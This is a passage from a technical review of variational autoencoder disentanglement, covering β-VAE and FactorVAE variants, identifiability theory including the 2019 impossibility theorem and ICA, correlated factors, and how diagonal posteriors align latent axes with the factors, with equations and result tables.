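A decoder that fits the data perfectly without a code achieves an objective value of $-H$. When β is above 1, no informative code can do as well. A linear decoder with a full noise covariance can fit Gaussian data perfectly without a code. The usual image decoders cannot fit images without one because they treat pixels as independent, so a β above 1 does not necessarily remove all information from the code.

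To prevent the collapse, Vu and colleagues add λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss. Solving their conditions for one axis gives an error of

$$\frac{\beta-1}{2\lambda},$$

provided that the axis has a larger variance than this. Otherwise the dimension still collapses. For example, β = 4 and λ = 4 give an error of 0.375 on the axes with variances 4 and 1, and the axis with variance 0.25 collapses. But β = 7 and λ = 8 give exactly the same solution. Vu and colleagues describe λ as a way to decouple information from the pressure towards independence. In the linear model, however, raising λ just offsets a higher β, and the code's dimensions are independent at every setting.

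They then took β-VAEs trained for 150,000 steps on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real and trained them for another 50,000 with the extra term, keeping the networks and the 15 code dimensions the same. The decoder produced pixel probabilities and had no noise to learn, and disentanglement declined more gradually as β increased than in the linear model. On all three data sets, a positive λ lowered the reconstruction error and kept MIG and SAP higher at large β.

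These comparisons hold β fixed. If λ partly cancels β, raising λ should improve both disentanglement and reconstruction in an over-regularised model, as lowering β would. A harder test is whether any pair of β and λ beats the best ordinary β-VAE on both measures. The researchers' procedure for choosing settings suggests that a trade-off remains, because its choice moved from low β to high β as they gave more weight to disentanglement and less to reconstruction.

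### A lighter KL term with a separate penalty on dependence

Lang and colleagues combine FactorVAE with AnnealedVAE's capacity target in bfVAE. The loss is the reconstruction error plus

$$\beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|+\gamma\,\mathrm{TC},$$

where $C$ rises from zero during training and a discriminator estimates the total correlation. Unlike FactorVAE, bfVAE can give the KL term a weight below 1 and still penalise dependence heavily.

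On their two simulated tables, which have four and six true factors, the averages and standard deviations over ten runs were:

| Table | Measure | bfVAE | FactorVAE | β-VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 columns | KL weight | 0.05 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.75 ± 0.29 | 2.13 ± 0.17 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 2.18 ± 0.18 |
| | FactorVAE score | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
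| 100 columns | KL weight | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 1.28 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 1.35 ± 0.08 |
| | FactorVAE score | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.13 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that FactorVAE reconstructs poorly and misses factors "50% of the time". The percentage refers to one of these two tables, since FactorVAE found three of the four factors in the first and all six in the second. Its reconstruction error was slightly lower than the ordinary VAE's on both, so the penalty on total correlation can't be the main cause of the poor reconstructions. A KL weight of 1 is too strong for such small tables, and FactorVAE has no setting that lowers it.

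All methods used the same networks, optimiser and code size, but not the same KL weight. The fairest test of the dependence penalty compares bfVAE with β-VAE on the smaller table, where both had a very low KL weight. Their reconstruction errors differed by less than the variation between bfVAE's runs, while bfVAE scored 0.99 for disentanglement and β-VAE 0.89. Here, penalising dependence improved disentanglement without clearly worsening reconstruction. bfVAE's capacity target may also have contributed, since β-VAE had none.

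Results on other data were mixed. On handwritten digits, bfVAE had a lower error than the ordinary VAE, 3.10 compared with 3.28, but on celebrity photographs its error was 9% higher. On both datasets, it scored about twice as high as FactorVAE on LSSI, which measures how little the dimensions' effects overlap. With a KL weight below 1, the objective is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, a guarantee that Kim and Mnih valued in FactorVAE.

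### Changing the prior

*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin, 2019) uses a small example with known components to test β = 5. It shows that, even when training started from the true model, this setting eliminated one component and made the other two perpendicular. The paper proposes changing the prior instead of the weight β.

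The standard normal prior gives a code and any rotation of it the same probability, but other priors favour particular directions. The positions in dSprites fill a square, so a prior with a flat top, closer to a uniform distribution, fits best when each dimension represents one coordinate. A prior with a sharp peak at zero, such as the Laplace distribution, fits better when the dimensions represent the sum and difference of the coordinates. The prior that Stühmer and colleagues use can also divide the code into groups, where dimensions can depend on others in their own group but not on those in other groups.

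They ran 1,280 experiments on dSprites, 3D faces and Cars3D and report that the prior significantly reduced the trade-off. It also supported disentanglement at β = 1, with no extra weight on the KL term. However, the user has to choose a suitable shape for the prior. As the dSprites example shows, a poor choice favours a code that mixes the factors.

### Leaving the detail to a second model

In another approach, one model learns a small, heavily regularised code for the factors, and a second model supplies the detail. Training the first model alone and then freezing it keeps its disentanglement scores from changing. The second model may have its own code, but if that code is large, it could also store the factors, and the decoder might then ignore the disentangled code.

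The second model can also fill in the missing detail at random, which makes images look sharper and more realistic but moves them further from the original. Suppose some detail in the image still has variance $e$ given the code. A decoder that outputs the average has an expected squared error of $e$. One that draws a value at random from that detail's distribution has an expected squared error of $2e$, because the drawn value varies independently of the true one.

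Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, train both parts together. Flow matching is a way to generate images by moving gradually from random numbers to an image, with a network that gives the direction at each point. Their method, SCFM, works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a training image $x$ into a short code $z$.
2. The program appends random noise $\epsilon$, so that $(z,\epsilon)$ contains as many numbers as the image.
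3. It mixes the two in a random proportion $t$, giving $x_t=(1-t)(z,\epsilon)+t\,x$.
4. The network learns to predict $(z,\epsilon)$ from $x_t$, which determines the direction of movement.

The same network is the encoder at $t=1$. A separate decoder takes only $z$ as input and trains with a β-VAE or β-TCVAE penalty, which encourages $z$ to separate the factors. To reconstruct an image, the model encodes it as $z$ but draws new noise for the rest, so two reconstructions of the same image can differ in detail.

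SCFM produced realistic images. Sumba and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, SCFM scored 2.117 and ordinary flow matching scored 2.137. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, SCFM scored 17.18, while a comparable model without labels scored 26.35. These gains came with a larger model, which needed about 2.4 times as much computation per pass as ordinary flow matching on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 times on ImageNet.

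SCFM also compared well with VAEs on disentanglement. With the β-TCVAE penalty, it had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.357 on Cars3D and 0.828 on 3D Shapes, compared with 0.140 and 0.613 for β-TCVAE. However, the baseline scores came from another group's paper, and the best diffusion-based method scored higher on 3D Shapes, at 0.952.

These results do not show that the trade-off has disappeared. Sumba and colleagues measured disentanglement on Cars3D and 3D Shapes but image quality on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using separately trained models. In addition, FID measures realism, not how closely a reconstruction matches its original. The penalty still limits the information in $z$, and the noise replaces whatever $z$ leaves out.

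### Larger networks and longer training

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Disentanglement Challenge*, left FactorVAE's objective alone. They won a 2019 competition on the MPI3D robot-arm data by giving the model more capacity and training it for longer, on the theory that better reconstruction would bring better alignment with the factors. Their results included:

| Competition stage and setting | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP |
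|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, 30,000 steps | 0.449 | 0.139 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Stage 1, 1,000,000 steps | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.389 | 0.155 |
| Stage 2, 256 code dimensions | 0.446 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.175 |
| Stage 2, 3,072 code dimensions | 0.543 | 0.668 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Longer training improved every score, and DCI disentanglement almost quadrupled. Studies that stop early may therefore underestimate what FactorVAE can do on complex images.

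The benefit of extra dimensions is doubtful. MPI3D has seven factors, so a code of 3,072 dimensions has more than 400 per factor. MIG and SAP fell almost to zero, as they would if many dimensions carried the same factor. The other two scores don't penalise duplication, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra dimensions alone can inflate DCI disentanglement.

Qiao and colleagues chose FactorVAE after comparing six methods at 30,000 steps, but that comparison contains apparent errors. The rows for β-VAE and AnnealedVAE are identical, and β-TCVAE has an implausible MIG of 0.98. Qiao and colleagues give no reconstruction errors for any model. Their entry shows that FactorVAE can improve a great deal without a new penalty, but the improvement may have come from longer optimisation rather than better reconstruction.

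## Why independence alone does not identify the factors

Larger networks, longer training and better estimators all bring a model closer to the best value of its objective. But even at that value, FactorVAE's code may still mix the factors, because a mixed code can have independent dimensions and fit the data just as well. This problem predates neural networks and is easiest to see with Gaussian factors.

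### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose two factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and standard normal, and a function $g$ turns them into an image. Now define

$$z_1=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},$$

which rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The joint density of the factors is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, so it depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves it unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore independent and standard normal too. A decoder that rotates $z$ back and then applies $g$ produces the same images with the same probabilities as before. But if $s_1$ is an object's size and $s_2$ its brightness, raising $z_1$ alone makes the object larger and darker at once.

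The same argument works for any angle. Statisticians have long known this as the factor rotation problem. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) start their review, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, from this problem and also explain it by counting equations and unknowns. When $n$ Gaussian factors mix linearly into $n$ observed variables, the mixing matrix has $n^2$ unknown entries, but the data supply only the $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries of a covariance matrix. With two variables, that gives three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined.

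A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different data distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The coin shows heads about 84% of the time both when μ = σ = 1 and when μ = σ = 2, so the two settings cannot be distinguished by any number of tosses. For the same reason, a larger set of images would not help distinguish the rotated factors from the original ones.

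### Linear mixing

Independence does determine the factors in one well-studied case, linear independent component analysis (ICA). ICA assumes that the observed variables are weighted sums of independent sources, $x=As$, with as many observed variables as sources. If at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to their order, sign and scale. ICA can therefore recover the original signals from several recordings of their mixtures.

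A case with two sources shows why. After standardising the data, the only unknown left is a rotation by some angle θ. If the rotated coordinates are independent, their log-density is a function of $z_1$ plus a function of $z_2$, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. For sources with smooth densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, that derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2\log p(z)}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}=\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\Big[(\log p_1)''(s_1)-(\log p_2)''(s_2)\Big].$$

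The mixed derivative of the joint log-density is zero when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. At any other angle, it is zero everywhere only if the second derivatives of the two sources' log-densities are equal for every combination of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so both must be the same constant. Only a Gaussian has a log-density with a constant second derivative, so one non-Gaussian source is enough to rule out mixing.

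ICA algorithms use the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. For example, excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable, and −0.6 for the sum of two independent uniform variables. An algorithm can therefore look for the weighted sums of the observations that are least Gaussian.

Penalising total correlation could find the right axes if images were linear functions of their factors and at most one factor was Gaussian. But the pixels of a dSprites image are not weighted sums of position and scale, and a VAE's decoder is a non-linear network. When any smooth invertible function can map factors to images, independence no longer guarantees that the latent axes match the true factors.

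### The theorem of 2019

The theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 covers any distribution of two or more independent, continuous factors. Let $z$ have $d>1$ dimensions and a density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq0\ \text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i,j,\qquad P\big(f(z)\le u\big)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u.$$

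By the first condition, every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every original factor. By the second, $f(z)$ has the same joint distribution as $z$, so its coordinates are also independent.

The proof constructs $f$ in five steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $P(z_i\le v_i)$ for a value $v_i$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the standard normal distribution function to each coordinate, which makes them independent standard normal variables.
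3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions.
4. Apply the normal distribution function to each coordinate, which makes them uniform again.
5. Undo step 1, so that each coordinate has the distribution of the original factor.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, and it works because independent standard normal variables stay independent under rotation. The other steps transform the factors into standard normal variables and back. The family is infinite because there are infinitely many suitable matrices.

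If the factors are already uniform between 0 and 1, steps 1 and 5 change nothing. A 45-degree rotation then gives these results:

| Factors | After step 2 | After step 3 | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0.18, 0.18) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| (0.9, 0.8) | (1.28, 0.84) | (0.31, 1.50) | (0.62, 0.93) |

Only the first factor changes between the first two rows, yet both new coordinates fall from 0.82 to 0.57. Both coordinates also change between the first and third rows, where only the second factor differs. Converting to Gaussian variables before the rotation and back afterward bends the coordinates so that the square of possible values maps onto itself and its points stay evenly spread. Rotating the square directly would have turned it into a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent.

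Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to show that independence can still favour some coordinates. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, its two Cartesian coordinates are independent, but its distance and angle from the centre are not. Independence therefore rules out polar coordinates, but it does not single out the Cartesian ones, because the curved coordinates in the table are also independent and uniform.

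### What was known in 1999

Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar conclusion twenty years earlier in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). They showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to represent the data by independent components, and they constructed families of such solutions.

The underlying construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952, uses conditional percentiles. For two dependent measurements, such as people's height and foot length, it replaces each person's foot length with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. One could also start from the sum of the two measurements and compute the percentile of foot length among people with the same sum. Almost any function of the data can serve as the first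 "independent component", because a second one can always be constructed to be independent of it.

In the height example, one of the original variables remains a separate coordinate. The 2019 theorem guarantees that there are also codes in which every coordinate depends on every factor, and it shows how to construct them. It also covers factors whose distribution changes under rotation, such as uniform ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the construction as a slight variation on the one from 1952, and Locatello and colleagues call their own conclusion "perhaps unsurprising". The theorem mattered more for its application to VAEs, which researchers had been training to disentangle factors without any proof that the original factors could be recovered.

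### Consequences for FactorVAE

Imagine a FactorVAE whose code represents each true factor in its own dimension, and suppose the factors are independent. Now apply $f$ to every code and let the decoder undo $f$ before it draws the image. Every part of the objective keeps its value:

- The reconstructions are the same, because the decoder ends up with the original codes.
- The mutual information between code and image is the same, because $f$ is invertible.
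- Total correlation is zero for both codes.
- The dimension-wise KL is the same, because each dimension keeps its distribution.

The two models also assign the same probability to every image. A perfect discriminator would output one half for every code from either model, whatever the value of γ. A more accurate estimate of total correlation would therefore help FactorVAE make the dimensions independent, but could not help the model choose between these two codes. If the codes follow the standard normal prior, $f$ can be a rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that assuming Gaussian latent variables makes the lack of identifiability even worse.

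The tie is exact only if the encoder can output any distribution of codes for an image. FactorVAE's encoder can output only Gaussians with independent dimensions. If an image's Gaussian has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, rotating it by 45 degrees creates a correlation of 0.8 between the dimensions, which the encoder cannot represent. Some rotations therefore change the ELBO, but any advantage this gives the true axes comes from the encoder's restriction, not from the total correlation penalty.

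*Disentanglement in Difference* tracked total correlation and MIG while β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE trained on dSprites. Total correlation fell in all three models, but MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined, as one would expect if independence and disentanglement are separate properties. The evidence is limited because the experiment used a single penalty weight of 4, about a tenth of the best γ in Kim and Mnih's experiments.

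### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns methods meant to work for any generating process. Suppose one program draws images from the factors in the first column of the table, and another draws the same images from the coordinates in the last column. The two data sets would be indistinguishable, so a method that recovered the factors of one would fail on the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model must favour particular solutions, and those solutions must be correct for the process that generated the data.

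Locatello and colleagues state that their theorem does not make unsupervised disentanglement impossible in practice, because real generating processes may have structure that a model can use. For example, a program that draws shapes at horizontal and vertical positions is simpler than one that draws them from curved coordinates, and the theorem does not cover methods that exploit such a difference. The 2026 proof by Simon and colleagues is compatible with the theorem because it restricts how the factors may affect the image.

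The theorem also does not give the probability that training will end in a mixed code. It proves that equally good mixed codes exist, but the network design and the training algorithm may make some of them hard to reach. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. The theorem does not directly cover discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites, which has three values.

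### When the factors are correlated

A code that mixes independent factors can have the same total correlation as the true code, and when the factors are correlated, a mixed code can have a lower one. Suppose that height and foot length, each scaled to a standard normal distribution, are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. A code that represents them separately has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. Their sum and difference are independent, so a code with one dimension for overall size (the sum) and another for foot length relative to height (the difference) has a total correlation of zero.

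FactorVAE gives total correlation a weight of 1 + γ. With γ = 35, the penalty is about 18 nats per image higher for the code that separates height from foot length than for the mixed one, if the other terms are equal. A higher γ or a more accurate discriminator favors the wrong code more strongly.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that even an ordinary VAE has this bias. Their result applies when the prior has independent dimensions, the true factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible function can turn the distribution of the factors into the prior. The model can then match the true distribution of the data only if its code mixes the factors. A disentangled model with an independent prior gives too much probability to combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as tall people with tiny feet, which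 leaves too little for common ones. If each image determines its factors, the average loss in log-probability is at least the total correlation of the factors, here 0.51 nats, because no distribution with independent factors comes closer than that to the true one.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with every factor labelled, a model cannot encode correlated factors in independent parts of its code. If one part determines height and another determines foot length, the two parts must share at least as much information as height and foot length do. Minimising that shared information therefore forces the model to discard some of what it should encode. The paper's method penalises only the dependence that remains after conditioning on the labelled factors.

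### Experiments with correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues tested how much this matters by sampling training images so that two factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ followed

$$\log p(c_1,c_2)=\text{constant}-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{c_1-\alpha c_2}{\sigma}\Big)^2,$$

where α matches the ranges of the two factors. They measured σ as a fraction of the factors' range. At σ = 0.2, one factor usually lies within about a fifth of its range from the value that the other predicts, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All other factors varied independently.

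They trained the six methods from the 2019 comparison with six penalty strengths and five seeds, which gives 180 models for each data set and correlation strength. The unsupervised part accounted for 2,880 of the study's 4,260 models.

To test whether a code mixed a particular pair of factors, researchers trained boosted trees to predict each factor from the code. They measured the strength of the link between a factor and a dimension by how much the factor's prediction relied on that dimension. They then ignored links weaker than a threshold and raised the threshold until no chain of links connected the two factors. The score is that final threshold, so a higher score means more mixing.

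| Factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
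| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On 3D Shapes, strong correlation raised the score of the correlated pair almost fivefold and hardly affected the others. The changes on dSprites and MPI3D were much smaller. A version of the score based on mutual information rose more clearly on dSprites, from 0.14 to 0.34, but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on MPI3D. The MPI3D models already mixed the two arm movements when these were independent, so correlation had less separation to remove.

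The results for the two main methods on 3D Shapes fit the argument about total correlation. For object size and orientation, the average scores over 30 models each were:

| Method | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| β-VAE | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

FactorVAE separated the two factors better than β-VAE when they were independent or weakly correlated, and worse when they were strongly correlated. FactorVAE's penalty on dependence between latents would explain both results, since it favours the true axes when the factors are close to independent and works against them when the correlation is strong. Träuble and colleagues do not report the spread between these runs, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

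Latent traversals showed the kind of mixing that the height example predicts. In the 3D Shapes model with the highest DCI disentanglement among the 180 trained at σ = 0.2, one dimension changed size and orientation together along the main line of the correlation, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. The model still retained information about both factors. It could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and orientation that never occurred in training, and the codes for these objects extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular way. A linear regression on only 100 labelled images lowered the average mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17.

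This mixing can matter when one factor is sensitive, such as a protected attribute that should not affect decisions about a person. Träuble and colleagues measured how much predictions of one correlated factor depended on the other. This dependence increased with the strength of the correlation.

The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation between two factors grew. They average over all factors, so one mixed pair has little effect. When the scores were restricted to the two correlated factors, only DCI disentanglement changed with the mixing. This weakens a 2018 result by Chen and colleagues, who used MIG to conclude that β-TCVAE could cope with correlated factors on 3D faces.

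The same problem affects a 2025 test by Jung and colleagues, whose method exchanges parts of codes between images and has no total correlation penalty. They correlated one, two or three pairs of factors in 3D Shapes, with three seeds per setting. DCI disentanglement was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between the uncorrelated runs. The FactorVAE score stayed between 0.93 and 1.00. They attribute this robustness to the absence of any penalty on dependence, which is plausible, but they report only scores averaged over all factors. The strength of the correlation is also unclear. They write σ = 0.1, which would be very strong on Träuble and colleagues' scale, but they also call it a "0.1 correlation", which would be weak.

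Another response is to relax the penalty. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) divides the code into groups and penalises only the dependence between groups, much as β-STCVAE does. Height and foot length could then share a group without raising the loss. The penalty would no longer push the model towards encoding their sum and difference, but it would not favour separate dimensions for the two either.

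## Why variational autoencoders often disentangle anyway

By the impossibility theorem, a mixed code can generate the same images as the true one. A variational autoencoder's objective may still favour one of them, because the encoder outputs only Gaussians with diagonal covariance, meaning that their dimensions are independent. Researchers adopted this restriction mainly to keep the computation simple. In 2018, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* still described the alignment of β-VAE's dimensions with recognisable factors as unexplained. Later work traced much of this alignment to the diagonal covariance, which FactorVAE shares with every other VAE discussed so far.

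### Linear decoders

Consider again Gaussian data with variances 4 and 1 along two perpendicular axes, and a linear decoder with noise variance $s=0.1$. Many decoders fit these data equally well. They all have the form

$$W=U(\Lambda-sI)^{1/2}R,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal axes, $\Lambda$ contains the variances, and $R$ is any rotation or reflection of the code. For a given $R$, the exact distribution of codes for one image has covariance

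$$\Sigma=\Big(I+\frac1sW^\top W\Big)^{-1}=s\,R^\top\Lambda^{-1}R.$$

Without rotation, the two dimensions are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.025 and 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.0625 and the correlation has magnitude 0.6. The encoder cannot represent this correlation, so the closest Gaussian it can output has a variance of 0.04 in each dimension.

*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences* (2026) gives the cost of this mismatch in closed form. With $P=\Sigma^{-1}$, the ELBO falls by

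$$\Delta=\frac12\Big[\sum_j\log P_{jj}-\log\det P\Big],$$

which is zero exactly when $P$ is diagonal. In the example, a 45-degree rotation costs 0.22 nats per image and a 10-degree rotation only 0.03. The preference for the principal axes is therefore real but weak near the optimum. Allen found that linear VAEs with diagonal posteriors trained notably more slowly than those with full covariances, because their axes took time to line up.

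If the variances along the axes all differ, only reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs keeps $\Sigma$ diagonal. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a linear VAE therefore has an identifiable optimum along the principal directions. But if two variances are equal, any rotation within that pair also keeps $\Sigma$ diagonal, and the objective is the same for every such rotation. The principal axes match the factors only if the factors change the observation in perpendicular directions.

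### Non-linear decoders

A non-linear decoder $g$ is almost linear over a small enough region of the code space. There its Jacobian $J$ takes the place of $W$, and column $J_j$ shows how the image changes when dimension $j$ moves slightly. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) uses this approximation to explain why a diagonal posterior favours perpendicular columns of $J$.

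Their argument concerns the reconstruction error caused by the encoder's noise. For independent noise with standard deviations $\sigma_j$, this error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|J_j\|^2.$$

When the posteriors are narrow, the KL term depends on the noise mainly through the product of the $\sigma_j$. For a fixed product, the error is lowest when each $\sigma_j$ is inversely proportional to the length of its column. This minimum error depends only on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes the lengths but not the volume that the columns span. The product of the lengths is at least that volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular.

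For example, Rolínek and colleagues take the decoder $(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\,-3x+y,\,5x-y)$, whose columns have squared lengths 50 and 3. If $\sigma_x\sigma_y=k$, the lowest possible error is $2\sqrt{50\times3}\,k\approx24.5k$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to $52.4k$. The best rotation makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error to $23.2k$. In effect, the VAE performs a principal component analysis around each code, with a separate set of axes for each region.

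Rolínek and colleagues proved that every optimum of this noise problem has perpendicular columns, but only when they held the mean reconstructions fixed and added a logarithm to the noise term. They also assumed that every dimension is either active with little noise or collapsed. On dSprites, the simplified KL term that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training.

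FactorVAE's dSprites decoder outputs pixel probabilities, so a result for squared error does not cover it directly. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the argument to other pixel models. They found that the best posterior covariance is approximately

$$\Sigma_x\approx\Big(I+\frac1\beta\,J^\top DJ\Big)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that weights each pixel by how sharply its log-likelihood curves. For Gaussian pixels every weight is $1/s$. A diagonal $\Sigma_x$ therefore favours columns that are perpendicular after this weighting. The approximation requires narrow posteriors and a decoder with little curvature.

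Kumar and Poole also proved that, if the original optimum is unique, a transformation of the code lowers the best achievable objective when it takes the posterior outside the family that the encoder can output. The rotation in the impossibility theorem would therefore usually change the ELBO of a standard VAE. The exception is again a rotation among dimensions with equal posterior variances. Kumar and Poole do not claim that this makes training reliable, since runs may stop short of the optimum.

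Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied the limit in which the decoder noise vanishes. They assumed an invertible decoder with as many code dimensions as pixels, and concluded that the ELBO approaches

$$\log p(x)-\Big[\sum_j\log\|J_j\|-\log|\det J|\Big].$$

When the noise is very small, $\Delta$ becomes the bracket, which is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular. On this account, the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability of the data causes the alignment. Allen reports several errors in the proof, including an inequality that fails for simple numbers and a curvature term dropped without justification. The formula agrees with the linear case, but the general theorem still needs a sound proof.

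### Allen's identity and two conditions

Allen replaces the approximations with an exact identity. For a decoder with Gaussian noise of variance $s$, the best Gaussian posterior satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^\top J-\sum_\ell\big(x_\ell-g_\ell(z)\big)H_\ell\Big],$$

where $x_\ell-g_\ell(z)$ is the error in pixel $\ell$ and $H_\ell$ is the matrix of that pixel's second derivatives. An encoder with a diagonal covariance can satisfy the identity only if the average on the right is diagonal too. Otherwise its ELBO stays below what a full covariance would allow.

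Allen then asks what a decoder must satisfy to be disentangled, meaning that the distribution of its noise-free outputs splits into independent factors with one code dimension for each. This holds if and only if two conditions do, for all $i\neq j$:

$$\text{C1:}\quad \Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}=0,\qquad\qquad \text{C2:}\quad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\Big\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\Big\|=0.$$

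Under C1, different dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions. Under C2, the strength of one dimension's effect does not depend on the value of another. The density of outputs is then a product of terms $p(z_i)/\|\partial g/\partial z_i\|$, each depending on a single dimension.

C2 is a strict condition, and even the true factors of dSprites, a simple data set, violate it. Moving a shape changes the pixels along its edge, and a larger shape has a longer edge, so the effect of position grows with scale.

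The identity also doesn't guarantee C1 and C2. It constrains an average over the posterior, not each code, and the off-diagonal entries of its two terms could cancel each other. Allen proves that if both terms are diagonal near an image's code, C1 holds there and C2 holds to a first approximation. These gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently.

Perpendicular columns limit reconstruction. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) argues that a diagonal posterior severely restricts the decoder, and develops VAEs with more flexible posteriors. But the practical effect may be small, since Allen found broadly comparable reconstructions of celebrity photographs with diagonal and full covariances at each β. The diagonal posterior thus seems to align the axes without the heavy loss of detail that a high β causes.

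### Experiments without a diagonal posterior

If the diagonal covariance aligns the axes, a VAE with a full covariance should lose the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites and on a simple artificial data set made by linearly mapping a square of points into three dimensions. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG. They also measured the distance to orthogonality, which is how far the decoder's locally perpendicular directions are from the code axes, so lower is better.

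| Model | dSprites: disentanglement | dSprites: distance | Linear data: disentanglement | Linear data: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.31 | 0.34 ± 0.35 |
| Autoencoder without noise or KL term | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.33 ± 0.18 |
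| Untrained random decoder | – | 1.86 ± 0.11 | – | 0.79 ± 0.21 |

β-VAE with a full covariance did little better than a plain autoencoder, although its prior still had independent dimensions. Even with a diagonal covariance, β-VAE was far from exact orthogonality on dSprites.

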